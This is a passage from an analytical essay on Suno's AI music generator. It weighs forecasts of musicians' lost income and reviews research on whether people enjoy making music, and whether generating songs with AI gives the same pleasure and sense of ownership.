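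Spark partly addresses the objection about pay, because some musicians will get money from Suno. But it doesn't pay anyone for recordings Suno has already used. The musicians who get money may include few of those whose recordings Suno used, and a grant to a new songwriter doesn't compensate a guitarist whose records helped train the model.

### Forecasts of lost income

TechRadar's quote-of-the-day article put the damage to musicians at a 25 per cent loss of income. This figure most likely comes from a December 2024 forecast by CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other authors. The consultancy PMP Strategy estimated for CISAC that 24 per cent of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or €4 billion in that year and €10 billion over five years.

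The consultants counted two kinds of loss. Generated music would take income from music made by people, and AI companies would use existing music without paying for it. They expected that by 2028 generated music would account for about 20 per cent of streaming services' revenue and about 60 per cent of the revenue of music libraries, which supply ready-made tracks for films and advertisements. They assumed that the rules governing AI companies would not change.

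The forecast depends heavily on how much generated music people will pay for, which nobody could measure in 2024. CISAC's members also had a reason to want a large number, since they were asking governments for stronger protection. The forecast may still be right, but "musicians will lose a quarter of their income" is a much stronger claim than "a quarter is at risk if nothing changes". Some things have already changed, and Suno now pays at least some owners of recordings for training data. But CISAC's figures cover songwriters and composers, who may see little of that money.

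### What has happened so far

The most alarming figures are for uploads. The labels' second complaint cites a Deezer report that AI tracks made up more than half of the streaming service's daily new uploads in July 2026. It is unclear how many came from Suno. According to Houghton, by mid-October Universal and Sony had also sued DistroKid, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, to reveal the scale of AI music.

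AI songs that are uploaded but never played cost other musicians almost nothing. Streaming services generally put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to how often people play each track. If AI songs get 1 per cent of the plays that count, everybody else's share falls by 1 per cent. AI songs would need about a quarter of the plays to cut other musicians' streaming income by a quarter in this way.

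They were nowhere near that in late 2025. Deezer reported that November that fully AI-generated tracks made up about a third of daily uploads but only around 0.5 per cent of streams. It judged up to 70 per cent of those streams to be fraudulent, which typically means that someone used bots to play the songs in order to collect royalties. Under a simple proportional split, other musicians would have lost about €5 in every €1,000 if Deezer had paid for all the AI streams, and as little as €1.50 if it had excluded the fraudulent ones.

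These figures come only from Deezer, and its listening figures are older than its upload figure. AI songs have become better and more numerous since then, and some have topped Billboard charts. Services that are worse than Deezer at catching bots may also pay more to fraudsters. But when AI songs made up a third of uploads, they got only 0.5% of the listening, so their rise to half of uploads doesn't by itself imply a large loss.

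Streaming data would miss some of the most likely losses, however. A café owner or small advertiser who generates a track instead of licensing one doesn't show up in Deezer's data. Woulard and the other plaintiffs say that Suno's songs reduce demand, lower prices and take licensing work away from independent musicians. One plaintiff, Magnus Fiennes, has composed more than 240 hours of music, including the score for the BBC series *Death in Paradise*, and has written for hundreds of advertising campaigns. Composers like him, and especially less successful ones, will plausibly feel the effects before pop stars do. PMP Strategy also expected this, so its forecast was much worse for music libraries than for streaming. But the musicians' claim is still an allegation, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much income anyone has lost.

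The labels are no more precise, and give no figure for lost sales. In August 2026, more than two years after they first sued, they were still writing that Suno "risks overrunning the market" and "has the potential to" generate competing music at great speed. They amended the complaint mainly to add the claim about YouTube, and parts of it are badly out of date (it lists 12 million users for Suno, when the company has had over 100 million). They may be saving their numbers for later.

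Overall royalties don't show a collapse either. CISAC's own members collected about 7 per cent more for music in 2024 than in 2023. Suno had launched its first test version only about eighteen months before the end of 2024, and the total can rise even while people who write background music lose income. Still, articles about the remark have tended to quote only the forecast loss and leave out the measured increase.

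A better estimate may come from the Boston case. Market harm is one of the four fair use factors, so both sides have good reason to hire economists. The first expert reports are due on 28 January 2027.

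## Do people enjoy the time they spend making music?

Since at least the early 1990s, psychologists have gathered evidence, mostly for other purposes, on whether people enjoy making music. Much of it bears on Shulman's guess that most people don't enjoy most of their music-making time.

Taken literally, Shulman's remark is a claim about people. To check it, a researcher would find out whether each person enjoyed more than half of the hours they spent making music, then count those who didn't. But it is easy to read the remark as a claim about hours, that most of the time spent making music is unpleasant, and one claim can be true while the other is false.

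Shulman's remark and this section's question are both about whether people enjoy making music in the moment, not whether it is worthwhile overall. Someone can find an hour of scales dull and still be glad she did it. Practising, playing for fun, writing and performing can also feel very different from one another.

### A hundred beginners

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people take up an instrument. Sixty give up after 20 hours each and enjoy 30 per cent of that time. The other 40 play for 1,000 hours each and enjoy 70 per cent of it.

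Shulman's claim about people is then true, since 60 of the 100 didn't enjoy most of their time. But those 60 played for only 1,200 hours between them, while the others played for 40,000. The share of all the hours that somebody enjoyed is

$$\frac{60\times 20\times 0.3+40\times 1000\times 0.7}{60\times 20+40\times 1000}=\frac{28{,}360}{41{,}200}\approx 69\%,$$

so the claim about hours is false.

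A researcher who surveyed an orchestra would meet only people who had kept playing, so she would wrongly conclude that nobody dislikes most of the time they spend making music. If she contacted members of the public at random moments, she would estimate the share of enjoyable hours fairly accurately, but she would rarely catch the quitters playing, because they account for only 3 per cent of the hours. To test the claim about people, she would have to find beginners before any of them quit, ask how they felt while they played, and count those who stopped.

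### What violinists think of practice

In 1993 the psychologists Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer published the study behind the 10,000-hour rule that Malcolm Gladwell later popularized. They argued that deliberate practice, which is structured, effortful work on one's weaknesses, isn't enjoyable in itself and that people do it because it makes them better. As evidence, they pointed out that athletes train much less in the off season.

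In one study, 30 violin students in West Berlin rated musical and everyday activities from 0 to 10 for relevance to their playing, effort and enjoyment. When rating enjoyment, they had to ignore the activity's results, since a person can like having a clean house without liking the cleaning. This is about as close as an interview can get to measuring enjoyment in the moment. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland and published both sets of ratings in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*.

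| Activity | Effort, Berlin | Effort, Cleveland | Enjoyment, Berlin | Enjoyment, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practising alone | 8.00 | 8.29 | 7.23 | 7.27 |
| Practice designed by a teacher | not asked | 8.21 | not asked | 6.49 |
| Practising with others | 6.97 | 7.10 | 7.57 | 7.87 |
| Playing alone for fun | 3.27 | 3.44 | 8.33 | 8.54 |
| Playing with others for fun | 3.93 | 4.23 | 8.60 | 8.86 |
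| Performing solo | 9.80 | 9.69 | 7.28 | 7.85 |
| Performing in a group | 8.14 | 8.09 | 8.07 | 8.36 |
| Household chores | 2.23 | 6.18 | 3.63 | 4.23 |
| Average of all activities | 5.03 | 6.05 | 6.52 | 7.02 |

In both cities the students found practising alone hard work and liked it less than playing for fun, but they rated it slightly above the average activity and far above housework. The Cleveland students also preferred it to social media and email (6.21). Ericsson and his colleagues were right that practice is less fun than play, but their own figures hardly support the stronger claim that it isn't enjoyable.

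Many of the 39 Cleveland students could have disliked practising alone despite its average rating of 7.27, but not a majority. At most 17 can have rated it 4 or below, because with 18 the average would have been lower than 7.27 even if everyone else had given it a 10.

Macnamara and Maitra asked separately about teacher-designed practice because Ericsson had sometimes defined deliberate practice that way, although the Berlin students had rated solitary practice in general. The Cleveland students enjoyed teacher-designed practice less than any other kind of playing on the list. This gives Shulman some support, but their rating of 6.49 is still on the pleasant side of the scale.

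The replication failed to reproduce a different result. In Berlin, the best students had practised more by age 18 than the merely good ones, but in Cleveland they hadn't. This counts against the theory that practice explains who becomes an expert, but it doesn't affect the enjoyment ratings, which barely changed in 25 years.

In the diaries that the Berlin violinists kept for a week, practising alone took up less than half of the time they spent on music, about 19 of 51 hours. The rest included lessons, rehearsals, performances and listening. Wang's concession that musicians arguably don't enjoy most of their hours seems too generous for these students.

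However, all of them had played for at least ten years and were studying music at a high level, so in the invented example they would be among the 40. They also rated each activity once, from memory, so their answers can't show what share of their practice hours they enjoyed.

### Asking people at random moments

Memory is less of a problem when researchers ask people how they feel during an activity. Bryson and MacKerron (2013), in *Are You Happy While You Work?*, used a smartphone app called Mappiness, which prompts its users at random times. Users rate how happy and how relaxed they feel on separate sliders from 0 to 100, then choose what they were doing from a list of 40 activities. The main analysis covers 1.3 million answers from 20,946 people in Britain who had jobs. It compares each person's answers with their own answers at other times, so singing doesn't get a high score merely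 because cheerful people sing more.

People's happiness was 6.95 points higher when they ticked "Singing, performing" than when they didn't. The activity ranked sixth of 40, behind sex, going to shows, visiting museums, exercise and gardening. The difference was 2.39 points for computer games, which Shulman hopes music will come to resemble, and 0.59 for browsing the internet. Singing and performing ranked only nineteenth for relaxation, at 2.89 points, perhaps because some of these people were on stage.

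"Sports, running, exercise" came fourth for happiness, with 8.12 points. Stebbings had compared making music to running, and these figures suggest that both are fairly pleasant while people are doing them.

But people can't easily answer a phone in the middle of a song or a run. The app asked what they were doing "just now", and Bryson and MacKerron accepted answers up to an hour after the prompt. Some of those 6.95 points may therefore come from relief at having finished or from applause. The results were much the same with other time limits, but even people who answered promptly had to reach a break in the music first.

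The list also has no category for practising an instrument. A guitarist working on a difficult passage might tick "Singing, performing", or "Hobbies, arts, crafts" (5.53 points), or both. The users were younger and much better off than the British public. And because the app samples moments, people who tried the guitar for a month and gave up will almost never be recorded playing it, as in the invented example. The app therefore provides good evidence about hours of singing and performing, but it is a poor guide to how many people dislike making music.

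In *From Music Making to Affective Well-Being in Everyday Life*, Koehler and Neubauer (2020) studied something closer to ordinary practice. They asked 1,042 hobby musicians, nearly all German, to fill in a questionnaire every evening for ten days, and received 8,045 reports. The participants played or sang on about half the days, typically for an hour, and were practising alone 59 per cent of the time.

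On days with music, participants reported more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. The differences were small, and music-making accounted for less than 5 per cent of the day-to-day variation in mood. Once Koehler and Neubauer allowed for stress and other influences, only the difference in positive feelings remained clear. That difference was linked to a stronger sense of competence and of acting by choice. It didn't depend on feeling closer to other people that day, perhaps because so much of the playing was solitary.

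These musicians were reporting on their whole day, so a dull hour of scales might not show up in their answers, and people may play more on good days. They had also been playing for 22 years on average and had to make music at least once a week to take part. Amateurs who stop enjoying music can quit, so few unhappy ones are left to survey. Koehler and Neubauer's results make it unlikely that practice is mostly miserable for people who keep it up, but they can't show how it felt to people who gave up.

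*Music & Well-Being*, a study by the Universities of Innsbruck and Jyväskylä, invites volunteers to report their mood during and after making music. It may provide better data on how people feel in the moment, but it, too, will probably attract people who like making music enough to volunteer.

### Flow

Musicians often describe their best playing as flow, a state of complete absorption in which they want to keep playing for its own sake. *Mapping the relationship between flow experience and music performance anxiety* lists nine signs of flow, including clear goals, a loss of self-consciousness, a changed sense of time, and a challenge that matches one's skill. According to *Live Music Performance*, flow occurs frequently in music-making. But it could be frequent and still take up little of the time people spend playing, as when a pianist has a moment of flow every day and is bored for the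 rest of the hour.

Researchers also tend to look for flow where they are likely to find it. Most of the studies reviewed in *When music “flows”* concerned performance. In the first part of *Inducing and disrupting flow during music performance*, eight college musicians each supplied a video of a performance in which they remembered being in flow, and described what had brought it on. This is a sensible way to learn what flow is like, but it can't show how common it is. The second part recorded when players went in and out of flow during a live performance, which at least allowed for changes within a piece.

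In one experiment in the 2015 review, expert pianists played the same excerpt five times. Their overall level of flow stayed about the same, although their concentration and their enjoyment of playing for its own sake varied between attempts. Experts can apparently stay absorbed through five repetitions, but Shulman's later point about repetition presumably concerned many more.

Practice may still be unlikely to produce flow. *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance satisfaction among professional musicians* describes a tension between the two, since deliberate practice takes conscious effort and flow feels effortless. A violinist who stops at every wrong note to find out what happened keeps interrupting her own playing. That would explain why the students in Berlin and Cleveland enjoyed playing the violin alone for fun more than practising it alone.

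The requirement that challenge match skill partly supports Shulman's reasoning. A beginner who wants to play the songs she loves will find nearly all of them too hard, and she may give up before playing becomes enjoyable. But the match depends on the piece as well as the player, so a good teacher can find a four-note tune that a child can become absorbed in.

Whose idea it was to play also seems to matter. *Motivation to Make Music Matters* (Koehler, Warth and colleagues, 2021), another diary study of hobby musicians, concluded that wanting to play for one's own reasons is important for well-being, possibly because it makes flow more likely. If the same is true of children, an hour of piano that a parent insists on will feel worse than an hour they choose themselves.

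*Predictors of flow state in performing musicians* calls flow an important source of motivation to stay involved in music. This worsens the bias in the research, because if people who experience flow continue and the rest quit, a study of established musicians will find plenty of flow even if it is rare among beginners.

### Who stops, and why

*Survival of musical activities* (Ruth and Müllensiefen, 2021) has the best figures on young people who quit music. It uses data on 3,303 pupils aged 10 to 17, from four schools in Britain and eight in Germany, and estimates that about half of those who made music had stopped by age 17. Pupils counted as having stopped only if they gave up all musical activity, including lessons, orchestras, bands and playing with friends.

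An estimated 86 per cent of them were still active at 15, 72 per cent at 16 and 49 per cent at 17. Shulman was right to expect his readers to know many people who had stopped around the end of high school.

The estimate is rough. Only about a third of the pupils took part more than once, and the figure for 17-year-olds is based on just 165 pupils, none of them boys. The questions covered the previous three months, so some of those who "stopped" may have started again the next term. People also cite other, often higher, dropout figures without any study that a reader could look up, so those figures are best ignored.

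Adults who never stopped making music are rarer still. Of the 3,512 people in *Musical activity in a subsample of the German National Cohort study* who had been musically active at some point, three-quarters had been active between the ages of 11 and 20. Only 476, or 14 per cent, had been active all their lives, and more than 100 of those were no older than 30. Shulman was therefore right to insist on counting the people who quit, because a study that excludes them misses most of the people who have ever played.

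However, quitting doesn't show that someone disliked most of the time they spent playing. Ruth and Müllensiefen's survey of earlier research lists loss of motivation as a common reason, but also money, lack of support and trouble getting to lessons. Some learners, especially guitarists, said they had stopped because they could already play as well as they wanted to. In the data from pupils, the clearest protection against quitting was a musical home, with parents who played or sang and encouraged practice.

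*The role of psychological needs in ceasing music and music learning activities* (Evans, McPherson and Davidson, 2012) reports a survey of people who had started learning an instrument ten years earlier. It covered their feelings of competence, closeness to others and freedom of choice at two times: when they were most engaged at high school and shortly before they stopped. Stopping was associated with a decline in these feelings. Many seem to have stopped enjoying themselves by the end, but the comparison implies that they had enjoyed music more before then. A teenager who enjoyed the clarinet for five years, hated it for one and then quit would still have enjoyed most of her time playing.

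Other learners may never have enjoyed making music much. *Motivational profiles in instrumental music learning* (2024) notes that some children are enthusiastic about learning an instrument while others find little joy in it, and attributes the difference to their earlier experiences, teaching and support. If that is right, some of the lack of enjoyment Shulman described comes from lessons, and better lessons would help, not just software.

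The late dropout also affects the invented example, where the quitters left after 20 hours. Someone who starts at nine and stops at sixteen can easily play for several hundred hours. If the 60 quitters had lasted 667 hours each and nothing else had changed, half of all the hours would have been enjoyable. If they had lasted any longer, the claim about hours would also have been true. But it is hard to believe that most of those who quit at sixteen spent seven years enjoying less than a third of their playing.

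### Pleasant hours and worthwhile ones

Paid work can be valuable overall even when people don't enjoy it in the moment. In the Mappiness data, people were less happy while working than during any other activity except being ill in bed. Yet people with jobs are considerably more satisfied with their lives than the unemployed, and few would quit because of one dull day. Stebbings and Wang think music, too, can be valuable overall without being enjoyable in the moment.

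The survey evidence on music looks nearly the reverse. Dolan and Testoni (2016), in *music, singing and wellbeing*, summarised earlier findings that people feel happier and more relaxed while performing music than at other times, but that people who perform are no more satisfied with their lives than people who don't, and perhaps slightly less. (MacKerron co-wrote the study of performers' moment-by-moment feelings, so it probably used the same app and shouldn't count as separate evidence.)

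Dolan and Testoni analysed large British surveys that distinguished between kinds of music-making. Neither playing nor singing was associated with higher life satisfaction. People who played for leisure in a group rated the things they did in life 0.29 points more worthwhile on a scale of 0 to 10. People who played in rehearsals or performances were slightly more anxious, by 0.20 points. The study found no clear link between writing music and any of its measures, including life satisfaction.

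This doesn't refute Stebbings, because his runners say they love running, not that it has made them satisfied with life as a whole. Life satisfaction also depends on health, money, family and much else. Even employed and unemployed people differed by only about half a point, so an hour a week at the piano could be well worth it without noticeably changing life satisfaction. People who are unhappy with their lives may also turn to music for comfort, which would hide any benefit.

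Asking people about music itself is more useful, especially people who gave it up, because they have the most reason to call it a waste of time. Ruth and Müllensiefen report earlier research in which people who had quit instrumental lessons usually valued the time they had spent making music and found it enriching, though they may have forgotten the dull parts.

### Which claim is true?

If Shulman meant that most hours of music-making are unpleasant, he was probably wrong. Committed players rate even solitary practice as fairly enjoyable, people are happier than usual when they sing or perform, and those who dislike making music soon quit, so they account for few of the hours. The evidence is weakest for children who are made to play for years, because nobody has measured how they feel from moment to moment.

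If he meant only people who still play, he was very probably wrong about them too. Psychologists have studied this group most, and there is little sign in any of the ratings or diaries that most players dislike most of the time they spend making music.

If he meant that most people find making music as a whole not worth the trouble, the evidence is thinner but goes against him. He has never quite said this, though the headlines came close to attributing it to him.

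His complaint about production software is harder to judge. He could be right that people hate routing audio channels and hunting for plug-ins, but these studies wouldn't show it, because the violinists, the app's users and the hobby musicians were almost all singing or playing.

No one has tested the literal claim that most people who try making music don't enjoy most of the time they spend on it. It could be true, since many people quit, some of them never had much fun, and counting each person once gives a short, unhappy attempt the same weight as a lifetime of happy playing. But people who didn't enjoy most of their time would have to outnumber everyone else who tried, including contented players, guitarists who learned what they wanted and stopped, and teenagers who had a few good years before losing interest.

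## Do people get the same things from generating a song?

Shulman could be wrong about how people feel while they make music and still be right that Suno gives them something just as good. A pianist may get an hour's pleasure from playing, a feeling that the music is hers, and slightly better technique. Generating a song won't improve her technique, but it might give her the pleasure and the feeling of ownership. Researchers have begun to test this, mostly with small groups and rarely with Suno itself.

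### Suno's own figures

Shulman argues that people enjoy the creating itself, because 90 per cent of daily users make something and, as he told Sequoia Capital in 2026, "by and large" they don't take it elsewhere. But generating songs is what Suno is for, so the fact that most users do it doesn't show that they enjoy it. Someone who enters a single prompt also counts as much in that 90 per cent as someone who spends five hours editing. Users may leave their songs on Suno because the fun was in making them, or because they don't think the songs are worth keeping.

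TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises an interview Shulman gave to a technology show that November, reports that the "overwhelming majority" of Suno's users love music but have never made it, though it gives no percentage. These users differ from the people in Shulman's January 2025 post, who had given up an instrument in frustration or burned out. If they have never made music, they can't say whether generating it feels the same as making it. They bring in revenue at roughly the same rate as Suno's heaviest users, so they evidently get something they will pay for.

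Suno describes its appeal as "come for the gimmick, stay for the joy", meaning that people might arrive to make a country song about a coworker and stay because they like creating. The best figures on how many stay come from a Suno investor pitch deck that Billboard obtained in November 2025. According to Radio X, citing Billboard, about 25 per cent of subscribers remain after 30 days. Weekly retention is 78 per cent for subscribers and 39 per cent for all users.

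Radio X doesn't define these measures, and they fit together only loosely. If 22 per cent of subscribers left every week, the share remaining after 30 days would be

$$0.78^{30/7}\approx 34\%,$$

which is somewhat more than 25. Either way, a lot of people who pay for Suno seem to stop quite soon. The company still doubled its subscribers to 2 million within a few months, so it must have kept finding new ones.

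People who leave Suno weren't necessarily disappointed. A woman who wants one song for her mother's birthday can subscribe for a month, get it and be happy. But she didn't keep making songs for fun, and if most subscribers are like her, people use Suno more to get a song than to enjoy making one. Also, like Stebbings's runners, the people who open Suno on a given day are mostly those who haven't quit.

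The figure of 7 million songs a day comes from the same pitch deck, according to 6AM Group's *Suno's AI Music Uploads Surpass Spotify's Entire Catalog Every Two Weeks*. Suno makes two versions for each request, so if the figure counts both, users make about 3.5 million requests a day. Neither number is a good measure of enjoyment. Someone who regenerates a chorus twenty times because it keeps coming out wrong adds far more to the total than someone who loves the first result.

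TBPN Digest (2026) reported from a later interview that by March 2026 nearly a quarter of the songs on Suno were covers, remixes or other reworkings of songs already there. This could mean that users listen and respond to one another, which would partly answer Adam Neely's complaint about loneliness. The figure could also include people reworking their own songs.

Some users like the results. In *Nobody wants to tell me why*, O'Brien describes people in Suno's Reddit forum who listen almost exclusively to songs they have generated. He finds this alarming, but people don't usually keep listening to music they dislike. His examples are anecdotes from a forum for enthusiasts, and they concern the pleasure of listening to music, not of making it.

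We can only learn how users feel by asking them. The largest study of Suno and Udio, by Casini and colleagues, instead analysed what people typed, and left closer, ethnographic work on particular groups of users to later researchers.

### The feeling of having made it

The nearest thing to a controlled test is *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* (2026), a study from Zhengzhou University in China. Wenting He gave 162 students 20 minutes to compose 30 seconds of music on a cyberpunk theme. Half had at least six years of formal musical training, and half had two years or less. They all used the same production software and AI tools, but the researcher varied how much the AI could do.

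At the low level of automation, the AI suggested chords or short continuations, and the student wrote the melody and planned the structure. At the medium level, it generated short phrases and rhythms for the student to rework. At the high level, it generated the whole piece from a prompt, and the student could make at most one small change. Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 7 their effort, how much they felt the piece was theirs, and how much they had felt in control.

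| Musical training | Automation | Effort | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years or less | Low | 4.70 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| Two years or less | Medium | 4.31 | 4.57 | 4.48 |
| Two years or less | High | 3.98 | 4.03 | 3.92 |
| Six years or more | Low | 4.96 | 5.23 | 5.18 |
| Six years or more | Medium | 4.38 | 4.71 | 4.63 |
| Six years or more | High | 3.28 | 3.82 | 3.45 |

The more the AI did, the less the students felt the music was theirs. The trained students reacted more strongly. Their sense of control fell by 1.73 points between the low and high levels of AI involvement, compared with 1.04 for the others. This may help explain why musicians object to Suno so much more than its users do.

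If most of Suno's users have never made music, the less trained students are the better guide to them. Even when the AI did nearly everything, these students' ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale, so they seem to have been lukewarm about the piece rather than alienated from it. That condition was also more restrictive than Suno, where users can write their own words and keep asking for new versions. The main gap is that Wenting He didn't ask whether anyone had enjoyed making the piece.

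Musicians who use a less capable tool report more ownership. *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (Krol, Llano and McCormack, 2025) describes a study in which eight practising musicians were asked to compose a song over four weeks with a program called Rhapsody Refiner. The musician has to supply a phrase first. The program then hides some of the phrase's notes, predicts replacements and offers the result as a variation.

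The musicians rarely liked a whole variation, but they found moments they wanted to use. This left them with plenty to do, and they felt in control of the process. They agreed less about how much of the finished piece was theirs. Some claimed all of it, while an electronic producer credited the program with 10 per cent. A drummer felt ownership of the song because of the work that had gone into developing the program's idea. The drummer didn't want more polished variations, the kind of output Suno's engineers have spent years working towards, because using a perfect one would make the song feel less like the drummer's own.

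Krol and colleagues conclude that tools meant to support ownership should require effort. They add that musicians enjoy making music "despite what some leaders in the technology sector might say", presumably with Shulman in mind. But they recruited people they already had contact with, who all made music before the study, and none used a song generator for comparison. The researchers accept that a novice would get less out of the program, and that some musicians don't care about ownership.

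Sturm did use song generators, and his account of making two albums shows that someone can enjoy a generated song without feeling that it is their own. He was astonished by how well Suno and Udio set his junk mail to music. When he gave Udio his own words about a bereaved man cycling to a graveside, a choir sang the line about the man's baby with a softness he hadn't asked for, and he found it extremely moving. But he knew he couldn't take credit for choices like these, though he wished he could, and he describes "a feeling of fraudulence, or a lack of legitimation as a composer".

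Sturm felt better about pieces for which he had also edited a video, work that was visibly his, and he was comfortable calling himself their author. But he is only one person, and an unusual one, since he studies these systems for a living and had composed before. Someone who has never thought of herself as a composer may simply be pleased, rather than feel fraudulent, when Suno generates a good tune for her.

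### Effort, or having a say

People feel less ownership when the AI does more, and the reason matters to Shulman. If ownership comes from hard work, taking away the work also takes away the ownership. If it comes from making decisions, he could remove the dull repetition and still let people make the decisions.

The argument for hard work draws on the IKEA effect, named after the flat-pack furniture company. As Wenting He summarises it, people value and feel attached to things they have worked to make, especially when they finish them. The effect concerns the finished object, so it has little to do with enjoying the work. Someone can hate building a bookcase and still love it afterwards. The importance of finishing also slightly favours Suno, because a beginner who abandons her first song has nothing to feel attached to, whereas Suno always delivers a song.

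In the Zhengzhou experiment, students who reported less effort felt less ownership. But the AI took over decisions as well as work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of less effort from the effect of making fewer decisions.

An experiment on writing comes closer. Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had 285 American students write a 1,000-word story without AI, then another with ChatGPT. One group could only approve or reject what ChatGPT wrote and was told not to offer ideas. A second group thought up and outlined the story, then left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT. A third worked with ChatGPT from start to finish.

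The groups took about the same time, but the students who only approved were less satisfied than the others. Readers also rated their stories as less interesting than the ones the same students had written unaided (4.72 against 4.96 out of 7). The students who planned the story and left ChatGPT to write it avoided the clearest losses. This suggests that making decisions about the story matters more than the time spent on it.

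The result applies fairly well to Suno. The students who planned the story roughly resemble Jeff Kaiser, who wrote his own lyrics and left the music to AI. The students who only approved resemble someone who types one line and keeps the better of two songs, though that person also chooses the subject. However, Hosanagar and Ahn used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and students writing a story for course credit may care less about it than Kaiser did about his songs.

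*Vibe Interventions* (2026) challenges the effort theory more strongly. Participants used AI-generated apps meant to help them change their behaviour. Those whose app fitted their personal profile felt more ownership of it than those with a generic one, though they had contributed nothing beyond that profile. When the researchers let people help design the app, the task became more demanding and they felt less ownership. The researchers' explanation is that people accept something as their own when they recognise themselves in it.

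Few people dream of designing an app to improve their habits, so the extra work may have seemed like a nuisance in a way that writing a chorus wouldn't. Still, a song about your own cat could feel like yours for the same reason. Shulman made a similar point about singing when he told Sequoia Capital that people grow much fonder of a song when they can hear their own voice in it. He gave this as a reason for letting users add theirs.

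Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *NoRe*, found evidence of this kind with Suno itself. They used several types of prompt to turn the journal entries of 15 young Koreans into songs. Some prompts followed strict rules that matched emotions to harmonies and tempos, while others let a language model choose freely. The participants preferred the songs from the freer prompts and felt that these reflected their entries better. So they recognised their own lives in the songs despite making almost no decisions about the music.

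Park and colleagues then built a journal that generated music from each entry. Fifteen people used it for seven days and wrote 50 entries, about one per person every other day. The music brought back their days vividly and helped them reflect on their feelings. That is worth having, and many Suno users may get it from a song about their own road trip. But it is closer to what people get from a holiday photograph than from learning to paint. Unlike someone who asks for a song about cheese, the participants were also writing about themselves every time.

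### The parts people want to do themselves

People may want a say in some parts of making a song more than others. *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 194 people aged 19 to 60 through Credamo, an online platform in China. Only 37 had formal musical training. Self-expression was a main reason they would make music for 62 per cent of respondents. They were more interested in defining the theme and shaping the melody than in collecting material, refining the piece or polishing it, tasks for which they preferred a professional's help.

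This partly supports Shulman. People would happily hand over refining and polishing, which are probably the jobs he had in mind when he told the Associated Press that perfect music takes many repetitions. Suno also lets all users choose the theme. But these people wanted to help write the melody too, and Suno writes all of it for anyone who only types.

They might struggle to use more control if they had it. Wu and colleagues asked people for a musical idea to give to an AI system, and classed 61 of the replies as stories and only 13 as musical instructions. One person offered "A whale falls and all things flourish", which specifies little about the music. The researchers then built a system that leads people from a story to musical features in small steps, and users felt more in control with it. That approach might involve untrained people better than a page of sliders would.

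However, the survey only recorded what people said they would like to do, which may not match what they would actually spend an evening doing.

Producers know from experience what they want to control. In *AI-Assisted Music Production*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2025) watched 17 producers spend up to an hour each making a track with MusicGen, an older model that generates music without vocals. Many found its loops inspiring, and several changed their plans because of something it produced. But they complained that the results didn't match what they had imagined and couldn't be edited. Sixteen of the 17 said they would use such a tool when looking for ideas, but only three thought its music was suitable for simply listening to. Suno's newer models and Suno Studio address some of these complaints, so these producers might well be happier with them.

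### How people feel about what they made with AI

The largest comparison of how people feel about making things alone and with AI covers creative work of every kind. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) reports three studies with 651 adults in the United States and Britain, who all used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled one thing they had made alone and one they had made with AI, and rated both.

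In the first two studies, people's positive feelings while making the work averaged about 5.5 out of 7 when they worked alone and 4.6 when they used AI. Intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) was also lower with AI, at 4.08 against 4.93 in the first study and 4.21 against 4.81 in the second. People who used AI also felt less authentic and more guilty, though their guilt was still low (2.16 against 1.48 in the first study).

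People therefore enjoyed working with AI less, but they still rated it around 4, which the scale labels "moderately". In the second study, the difference in motivation disappeared once Carson and colleagues allowed for how much effort people said they had made, but the difference in positive feelings remained. This suggests that people enjoy AI-assisted work less for some reason besides its being easier.

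The researchers think the reason may be love, because people felt they had put less of it into the work they made with AI, and this went along with feeling less authentic. In the third study, they tried to test this explanation by asking some people to dwell on what they had felt passionate about in their unaided work, and others on what they had felt indifferent about. The exercise made no significant difference to how much love people saw in the work, so the evidence for the explanation remains correlational.

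The study's design also favors unaided work. People asked to recall something they made by themselves will probably think of a story or a scarf they were proud of, not the guitar they gave up after a month, and Shulman was largely complaining about experiences like the guitar. Most of the works people recalled were writing or visual art, and the study gives no separate results for music.

These results are also hard to apply to Suno because everyone in the study had made things both with and without AI, so they had a real choice between the two. If most of Suno's users have never made a song, they aren't giving up a more satisfying way of doing it. For them the useful comparison is with whatever else they would have done that evening. Shulman suggests an hour of scrolling, which isn't very hard to improve on. The deaf and hard-of-hearing songwriters who worked with Choi and colleagues described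 becoming absorbed in the music and feeling calmer, but none of these studies compared making songs with AI to other ways of spending the evening.

### Towards instruments or away from them

Suno could lead some people to take up an instrument and others not to. A man who generates a song he loves may learn four chords so he can play it at a party. A girl who would have asked for guitar lessons may decide that she can already make songs. None of these studies counted lessons or instruments, so they don't show which happens more often, but some are relevant to parts of the question.

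The most worrying evidence for music teachers comes from office work. In four experiments with 3,500 participants, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, some people used ChatGPT for one task, such as drafting an email or a performance review, and then did another without it. Braun (2025) reported in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* that their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. The researchers' explanation was that people felt less connected to the work when they didn't feel fully in charge of it.

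If the same thing happens with music, an evening with Suno could make the next morning's scales feel duller. But the participants were doing assigned tasks, and the second task gave them no tune to look forward to. The experiments also can't show whether the boredom would last or put anyone off for good. At most, they give a reason to expect some discouragement among people who already practise.

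*MusicScaffold* (2025) found that adolescents who used ordinary prompt-based music generators showed little wish to express themselves with them unless somebody required it. One benefit they mentioned was finishing the teacher's assignment. Their confidence didn't improve much, and one admitted to having no idea how to express anything musically without the tool. That doesn't establish that the tool was to blame, because a pupil with no training might have said much the same before using it. The study also proposes a better kind of tool, so the researchers had some reason to find fault with the existing ones.

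Other research on teaching is more hopeful. *Beyond prompt engineering*, a study of learners who compose with AI, cites earlier work in which doing so widened what students could do creatively. It also warns that students may relate differently to a piece if the AI composed most of it. Much probably depends on the teacher, who can ask a class to explain a generated chorus, change its chords or play it.

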